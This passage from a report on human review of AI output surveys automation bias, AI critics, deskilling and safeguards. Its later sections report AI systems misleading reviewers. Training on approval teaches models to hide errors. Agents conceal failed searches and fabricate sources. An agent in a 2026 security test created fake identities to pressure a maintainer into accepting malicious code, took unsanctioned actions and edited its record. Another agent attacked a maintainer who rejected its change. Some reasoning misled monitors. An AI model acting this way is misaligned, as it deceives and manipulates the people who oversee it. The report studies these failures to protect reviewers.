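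When an AI's answer is wrong, its explanation should contain a fault the reviewer can see. If the AI states a claimant's income and links to the relevant line of the payslip, the reviewer can spot a mismatch in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the claimant qualifies may contain no visible fault, even if the conclusion is wrong. In the maze experiment, every wrong answer came with a visible fault, but real explanations don't guarantee one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

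*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) tested explanations of an AI's general bias rather than of its individual answers. In the study, 48 Americans without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on real criminal records. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right exactly half the time. In one condition, a chart also showed how strongly the AI supposedly favoured one ethnic group.

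The chart did not make people more accurate: they were right about 60 percent of the time alone, with the AI, and with the AI and the chart. They agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that could be chance. Their rating of the system's usability fell from 72.8 out of 100 without the chart to 65.2 with it. The researchers had filled the charts with random numbers, so nobody could have used them to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

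Daish and colleagues report fairer decisions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with both the AI and the chart. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. A participant who treated both groups identically and was right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study had ruled this problem out. Still, the measured gaps are so close to those expected by chance that the fairness result is hard to accept without a replication that uses the same number of decisions in each condition.

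### Warnings from other models

A warning shows reviewers which answers to doubt, so they can concentrate on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

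Three models from different companies produced the rating. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registered plan, each model produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The rating was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent.

According to the trial's abstract, physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is probably the best evidence that a small change to the screen can help professionals who work with a language model. But the true benefit could be trivial or large, and the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

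The warnings also shift the physician's trust from one model to a panel of models. One of the three raters in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, so the model that gave the advice also helped rate it. A physician who becomes careful when she sees a red light may be following the panel as readily as she would otherwise have followed ChatGPT.

This matters most when the panel misses an error. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the panel shows red for 40 of the wrong cases and 95 of the 950 correct ones. About 30 percent of the physician's 135 red cases are then wrong, so they are worth checking carefully. The other 865 cases contain 10 errors, or about 1 in 87. She has good reason to check these less carefully, and the prevalence effect makes her even less likely to catch the 10 errors.

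In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers spotted fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat a missing warning as reassurance. A hospital that installs warnings should therefore measure separately how many errors its doctors catch when no warning appears.

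### Critics that name the flaw

An AI critic is a model that describes possible errors in another model's output. Unlike a warning with no explanation, a criticism such as "this loop skips the last record" gives the reviewer something specific to check, so she can confirm or dismiss it without trusting the critic.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critic models to find faults in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63 percent of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. Human reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The reviewers' main contribution was thus to filter out false alarms, a useful but smaller role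 than finding the errors.

The kind of help reviewers get also matters. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust matched its reliability better. This agrees with the maze experiment, since evidence makes checking easier, whereas people given a verdict can skip the checking.

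A critic shares the main weakness of the traffic light, because a reviewer may stop searching once she has dealt with its list. Some offices might have her search part of the file herself before the list appears. That combines a critic with deciding first, and it needs a test of its own. (A critic can also mislead the reviewer deliberately, which is a separate danger.)

### Training and accountability

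Lessons about AI errors did not fully protect Skitka's students or the Pakistani physicians. Experiencing failures seems to work better than hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, but the method takes little work, because an office can build the exercises from its own AI's past mistakes. After training, the office could continue the exposure by inserting deliberate errors into reviewers' work and giving them feedback.

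Accountability can help too, depending on what the reviewer has to account for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The Polish clerks were accountable mainly for disagreeing. Sánchez cites Sokol, who writes on medical ethics and recommends that doctors justify agreeing with an AI as well as disagreeing. They should record why they accepted or rejected its recommendation, and "the system said so" should not count as a reason. Writing a reason for every approval would be slow and would soon produce stock phrases, so an office might ask for reasons for only a random sample of approvals.

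The evidence on bonuses is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a bonus reduced reliance on wrong answers in a maze task, while the 75-pence bonus in the emissions experiment had no effect. One possible reason is that more effort helps people solve a maze but doesn't help them apply accounting rules they don't understand.

Reviewers also have to find the work bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to settle borderline cases, or to look for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design recommendations from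 these workshops and from research on job satisfaction, but they did not test whether following the recommendations helps reviewers catch more errors.

### Keeping skills alive

A reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, four Polish centres introduced such software. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

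The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment. But the comparison was not randomised, so changes in the patients, the season or how the clinics were run could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether it lasts.

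Even if the loss is real, the software may be worth having. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a clinic saw both the loss and this gain at the reported sizes, its average detection would improve as long as doctors used the software in more than about 30 percent of procedures. This calculation may overstate the benefit. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial that uses Norwegian registry data, notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned how much the software helps. It also says there is little evidence on whether doctors learn or lose skill over time.

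The usual remedy is regular practice without the AI. Bainbridge recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift, and an experiment supports her. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored an automated engine display during a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Participants in some groups took over the automated task for ten minutes partway through, and afterwards they noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored.

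That experiment measured attention within a single day, and skill over months may behave differently. The Polish doctors still averaged 34 colonoscopies each without the software in the second period, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the software caused the fall, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may need to be more frequent, or to include feedback on what the doctor missed. Sánchez suggests auditing doctors' unaided performance, which would at least show a hospital whether it has a problem, but labels this a proposal that needs testing.

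### An inventory of measures for AI agents

Most of these experiments involved a single answer, such as a diagnosis or an exit from a maze. Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out work in many steps. The inventory has six groups, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view first; answer a question such as what would change your mind | Experiments on answering first, with gains and losses |
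| Decision design | Set limits for the agent; review related changes together; automate routine checks | Experiments on clearer permission prompts; batch review is a proposal |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times and overrides; plant known errors | Seeded errors in baggage and search tasks; the rest is largely a proposal |
| Training and exercises | Practise unaided; learn to notice one's own lapses | Small simulator studies of training |
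| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | A simulator study of taking back control; breaks are a proposal for agents |
| Role design | Choose experts; give them no stake in approval; drop volume targets | Experiments on accountability; the rest is a proposal |

Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, assuming that someone who no longer asks has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak review.

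Review times may be a poor warning sign. In the emissions experiment, they did not predict whether a judgement was right. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to rate employees, and that people change their behaviour once a number becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

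These studies recommend combining measures, partly because some measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. A tired reviewer may ignore a prompt to reflect, but a scheduled break or an audit by a colleague happens anyway. This is a good reason to start with schedules and audits, although none of the studies tested the combinations.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues built the inventory around the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". This claim extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents.

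The claim combines two effects with different evidence. Within a session, people approve more dangerous commands as prompts accumulate, though they may be learning that danger is rare. The colonoscopy study suggests that doctors lose skill over months, but they were using an AI's help, which is not quite the same as supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Essay writers aren't reviewers either, and a change in brain activity during a task doesn't show that someone has become worse at it. The claim is plausible, but no experiment cited here followed people who only reviewed an AI's work and measured their judgement before and after.

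Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Authorising an agent's actions is harder than judging search results, but Bansal's participants did learn to ignore the AI when its mistakes were obvious, so adaptation probably depends on whether reviewers find out when they were wrong.

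Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations, logs and tools will solve the problem, and several of their own measures are tools. But they argue that no interface can fix exhaustion, missing expertise or a manager who rewards speed. The Robodebt staff, for example, had volume targets that a better display would not have removed.

The third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such systems don't exist yet, and that training on people's approval can't produce them if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which weakens human correction further. They could turn out to be wrong about what training can achieve. But to find out whether it had such a well-aligned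 system, an organisation would need people who can still recognise errors, at least in a random sample.

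## Protecting reviewers from being misled by the AI

Ordinary AI mistakes do not depend on who is checking them, but other wrong output takes a form that gets past reviewers. This happens either because training favoured whatever earlier reviewers approved or because the system needs the reviewer's approval to complete its task. Closer attention may not help in these cases, because the reviewer may be focusing on the part that misleads her.

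### Error, flattery, concealment, deception, manipulation

Suppose an agent has to confirm a benefit claimant's income and write a recommendation for a caseworker to approve. The table shows five ways the recommendation could lead the caseworker to a wrong decision.

| Conduct | Example | Does the label imply a goal? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent misreads a payslip | No | Compare the figure with the payslip |
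| Flattery | The caseworker remarks that the claimant looks eligible, and the agent agrees | No | Give the agent the same file with the opposite remark |
| Concealment | The agent could not open the bank statement and leaves this out | Not necessarily | Compare the report with the log |
| Deception | The agent reports that it checked the bank statement | Yes, in the strict sense | See whether the false statements stop when they no longer achieve anything |
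| Manipulation | The agent dwells on the family's possible eviction tonight, so the caseworker hurries | No, as defined here | Compare decisions with and without the message |

Deception in the strict sense means causing a false belief because the belief serves some purpose. One false statement doesn't prove deception in this sense, since language models also make false statements that benefit no one. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for any systematic tendency to produce false beliefs. An AI can also manipulate a reviewer with a true statement, such as that a family faces eviction.

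### What training on approval rewards

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused questions: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and whether the second model predicts a good rating. Training directly optimizes only for the predicted rating.

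If the raters miss some faults, a wrong output that looks right earns the same reward as a right one. The share of outputs that a reviewer approves is:

approval rate = accuracy × (1 − false override rate) + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate)

The benefits reviewer catches 40 percent of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 2.9 percent of its correct outputs. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, she approves 89.7 percent of its outputs. If training halves the model's errors, her approval rate rises to 93.4 percent. If training instead makes the same errors harder to see, so that her catch rate halves, it rises to 93.7 percent. Training that rewards approval would therefore favor hiding errors slightly over removing half of them, even if nobody intended this, and hiding them may be easier to learn.

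In a simple example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people watch short video clips and choose the better attempts. The hand had no concept of a viewer to fool, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

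#### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would have this effect on language models. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choices, and another to write short programs. To judge the answers, they hired 35 people through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

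| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

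The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59 to 35 percent, which is worse than chance. Their comments suggest how this happened. The trained model picked or invented supporting evidence and made arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs written after training were harder to read, contained fewer of the faults people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

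The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and they got about 40% of their judgements wrong even before the training. A reviewer with time to read the source should do better, but many real reviewers have about as little time as the evaluators did.

The programming result needs a different caution because its training reward used no human ratings. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a much longer set. This reward correlated with human judgements (0.59) almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The result shows what happens when training rewards a typical weak check, which is similar to training on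 human ratings but not quite the same.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did no better than chance, although the same method had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had planted in a model. A company that tests its lie detector only on planted lies may therefore learn little about whether it works on faults that training has hidden.

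#### When tired approvals become training data

Approval is a weaker training signal when reviewers have stopped checking what they approve. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent as prompts accumulated. If they had refused 3 percent of safe commands throughout, a safe command would have been 14 percentage points more likely to be approved than a dangerous one early in the session, but only 2 points more likely late in the session. An agent trained on the late approvals would then have a seventh as much incentive to avoid dangerous commands as one trained on the early approvals.

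This is one step in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues predict, in which the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". They add that companies often judge deployed agents by completed tasks and by how rarely users object, so a company could start the loop without collecting any formal ratings. A developer that relies heavily on automated tests, which don't tire, would weaken the loop, though Wen's programs show that models can learn to exploit easy tests too.

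### Flattery and persuasion

People like models that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which flattering models endorsed users' conduct more often than other people did. Users preferred these models to less flattering ones and trusted them more, and people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users rated conversations favourably even as their beliefs or actions drifted away from reality.

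These people wanted advice about their own lives, so the effect on a professional reviewing a case file could be smaller, but the arithmetic still applies. Suppose an AI agrees with a reviewer in 95 percent of the cases where she is right and 90 percent of those where she is wrong. If she was 80 percent sure before asking, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 81 percent, though many people would take it as solid confirmation.

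This complicates the advice that reviewers should record their own view before they see the AI's answer. If the AI can read a reviewer's recorded view, its answer may simply follow it. An office should keep that view out of the AI's input.

Experiments on persuasion test whether an AI can lead people to an answer they have not already reached themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while chatting with a person or a language model that pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The model persuaded more people than the human persuaders did, towards both right and wrong answers, even though the humans could earn a bonus for success.

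Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, also in 2025, tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. Messages dense with factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. An agent's report is also dense with factual claims, and a busy reviewer will not check them all, although a political opinion is easier to shift than a caseworker's reading of a payslip she can open.

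### Agents that hide failed work

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) looks at agents that met an obstacle, such as a missing source, but still delivered a result that looked complete. In one case the log contained the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a confident answer that no valid source supported. A doctor who read only the answer would not have known that the search had failed.

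Some agents went further. After a first attempt failed, they wrote a synthetic report, then opened and analysed it as though it were a source. The result looked coherent because all of it was based on the same fabricated report. The cases covered medicine, finance, economic reporting, puzzles and public policy, and involved several model families. The paper therefore attributes the behaviour more to a general incentive to finish the task than to the design of any one model.

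These ten cases were illustrations, so they can't show how often agents behave this way. The failed search was in the agent's own records when it wrote the answer, so the conduct was concealment rather than ordinary ignorance. It is harder to say whether it was deception in the strict sense, but the doctor has reason to want the log either way.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer who had never agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's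 Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. Such projects rely on maintainers, often volunteers, who read proposed changes and decide whether to accept them. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

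The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its staff had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. They learned of the problem when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

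The maintainer had advantages over many reviewers because he could read the code itself and gained nothing from the agent's success. The fake supporters made the change look popular but added no evidence about what it did. His refusal is only one case, so it is very weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such a change.

An AI can also pressure a reviewer after the reviewer rejects its work. According to Anthropic (2026), in a case outside testing, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It is unclear how much the person running the agent had encouraged such behaviour.

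#### What the test conditions limit

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, a combination unavailable to the public. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but this rate applies only to a very hard task under these conditions.

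In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet access. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious change, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of replays in which it continued to 3 of 25.

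Every replay began one step before the attack, so these rates apply only to runs that had already gone badly wrong. A model also counted as "continuing" if it prepared an attack without carrying it out. For a broader picture, the team built 100 simulated exercises and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or less.

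A low attack rate isn't always a sign of restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that someone was testing their conduct, which may partly explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

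The replays suggest that an agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer who relies on it. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was fictional because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects contain one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they say the evidence for that cause is indirect. In a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar conduct because the reasoning it read made the actions sound acceptable.

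### Does it matter whether the AI meant it?

A sceptic can read the July incident as role-play. Security exercises are full of invented companies and employees, and a model that has learned from such material might continue the fiction with anyone it encounters. The test was artificial, and in some runs it looked impossible to solve honestly. The model also does not seem to have had a stable intention, since it called the attack harmful when asked but continued it while working on the task.

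The possibility that the agent was role-playing is a good objection to the idea that Mythos 5 had a lasting plan to harm someone. AISI's own explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Role-play is a weaker explanation of the replays, where the summary stated in many ways that the maintainer was real. Role-play also isn't confined to tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. If that share held for an office's tasks, an agent would treat about 8 of every 1,000 real cases as possibly fictional.

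The maintainer faced the same fake accounts and malicious code whatever the model's reasoning contained about him. Models misled Wen's evaluators without being asked to, and the robot hand misled its viewers even though it had no beliefs. Reviewers need protection in all of these cases.

An agent's intent affects how far an office can trust its audits. If an agent leaves out failures from trained habit, it will also do so during an audit, so a random sample measures the problem. But an agent that pursues a goal and can recognise an audit might behave well only during the audit. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misalignment as still at an early stage, because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than establishing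 whether it can.

An office will rarely know which kind of agent it has, so it should prefer protections that work on both kinds, especially audits of real cases that the agent can't tell apart from any others.

### Evidence the AI did not write

The best protection is to give the reviewer information through a channel the AI doesn't control. For the robot hand, a second camera would have been enough. A caseworker can look at an income record that the office's own software fetched from the employer, and the maintainer could read the proposed code instead of the comments praising it. The AI should be able to read such records but not change them.

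Evidence that the AI selects is only a partly independent check on its answer. An AI may link to the right line of a payslip but leave out the next line, which contains a deduction that changes the answer. Wen's question-answering model won approval partly by cherry-picking evidence. A reviewer could follow the AI's links in most cases and read the whole document in a small random sample to estimate how often the AI's selection misleads.

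Checks also become less useful once training can teach a model to pass them. The programs in Wen's study passed the kind of simple test that evaluators tended to write but failed the full test sets, which averaged 34 tests. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training, and reviewers should vary the checks they use.

Gathering independent evidence takes time, which brings back the burden of full review. For some judgements, such as whether a policy summary is balanced, no outside record provides the answer. The reviewer then has to read the sources herself or accept that she is relying on the AI.

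### Comparing the log with the report

A log of an agent's actions can expose concealment that the agent doesn't report. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. Software outside the agent's control has to keep that record, because an agent that can edit its own history may do so. Mythos 5, for example, edited its public activity.

Nobody can read every log, but a fairly simple program can list the failed steps and check whether the agent's report mentions each one. The program should also mark every file the agent created. Otherwise, if an agent writes a synthetic document and then reads it, the log will show that it successfully opened a source. The comparison should focus on actions, because an agent's written reasons can make a harmful action look acceptable to a person or another AI.

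Reviewers can catch concealed failures by comparing randomly chosen reports with their logs. If an agent conceals a failure in 1 of every 50 tasks, a reviewer who checks 149 reports has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deleted file. The agent should report that the file is missing. An agent that passes this test may still hide other kinds of failure, and a reviewer cannot tell from any log that an agent read the right document but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

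### A second reviewer, and rules for how the AI may ask

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews an agent's output should not benefit from its approval. A user who wants the task finished has a reason to believe a report that it is finished. A second reviewer without that interest can help, but much less if she reads the same persuasive text. In Wen's experiment, evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers after the model was trained with the first reward. If two reviewers made independent mistakes at that rate, both would accept 42 percent of wrong answers. If both fell for the same arguments, the figure would stay at 65 percent. The second reviewer should therefore examine the underlying evidence before she sees the AI's argument or the first reviewer's verdict.

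An office can also restrict how an AI agent addresses its reviewers. Each request could follow a fixed form that states the proposed action, the evidence for it, and any steps that failed or remain uncertain. The form would exclude praise, appeals to sympathy and unsupported deadlines. The system that delivers the request should attach the agent's verified identity, so that one agent can't pose as several supporters. After a refusal, the office could require new evidence before the agent resubmits, and could send the new request to a different reviewer.

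These rules would have blocked the fake supporters inside an office, but not on a public website where anyone can open an account. They do less to stop an AI from misleading reviewers through its choice of facts. Factual claims were the most persuasive ingredient in Hackenburg's experiments, and a form that requires evidence encourages the AI to make them. A strict form can also leave out something the reviewer should know, such as a real deadline, so it needs a field for urgency that she can check against another record. The case for these rules rests on research into persuasion, so an office that adopts them should measure whether its reviewers' catch rate improves.

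### Auditing approvals before training on them

Developers who train AI on people's approvals can check the approvals first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such training can support oversight only if someone compares the approvals with an independent measure of review quality. An expert with enough time could judge a random sample again. The developer could then drop or discount approvals from long sessions, or from groups of reviewers who missed many seeded errors.

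Auditing can also change what pays. Suppose each approval earns the model one point. Auditors re-examine a random tenth of the approved outputs, and the model loses the point and nine more for each wrong output they find. An error that gets past the first reviewer then earns, on average:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

Hiding an error from the reviewer no longer brings any reward. If the auditors catch only half of the errors they examine, the penalty has to be 19 points instead of 9.

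If the penalty is large, an auditor who wrongly rejects a correct output teaches the model to avoid correct answers that look suspicious. Errors that also fool the auditors still earn the full point, so training will favour them over errors that fool only the first reviewer. Better auditors make undetected errors rarer and harder to produce, but no audit by people removes the incentive entirely.

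An office that buys an AI usually can't audit how the developer trains it. But it can find out whether the developer receives the approvals given by the office's staff, and withhold any it would not trust.

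## Judging whether human review is real or only formal

Under European and British data protection law, an organisation's duties depend partly on whether a person took a real part in a decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to claim human review even if their staff approve everything the AI recommends. Regulators and auditors have to work out afterwards what the staff did.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

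Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

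In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EU's board of data protection regulators. Software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

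Because the regulator found no human involvement, its decision gives little guidance on how much is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the review was real.

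The most important ruling on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's step counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work.

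After this ruling, a person's signature at the end of the process does not settle whether the decision was automated. The Polish clerks, who overrode fewer than 1 in 100 of the computer's results, might well have failed the Court's test. But the Court set no percentage, and reviewers may also agree with a score because it is good. An auditor can investigate this by having experienced staff decide a few hundred of the same files without seeing the score. If they depart from it in 10 percent of files and the official reviewers depart from it in 1 percent, the score is probably steering the reviewers. (It could still be right more often than the staff are.)

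Regulators have few court decisions to build on. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a comment that the lack of precedents makes the task harder. The authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This requirement is sensible because reviewers tend to add most when they have information the system lacks.

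EU data protection law may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on simplifying the law. The current Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a new text.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

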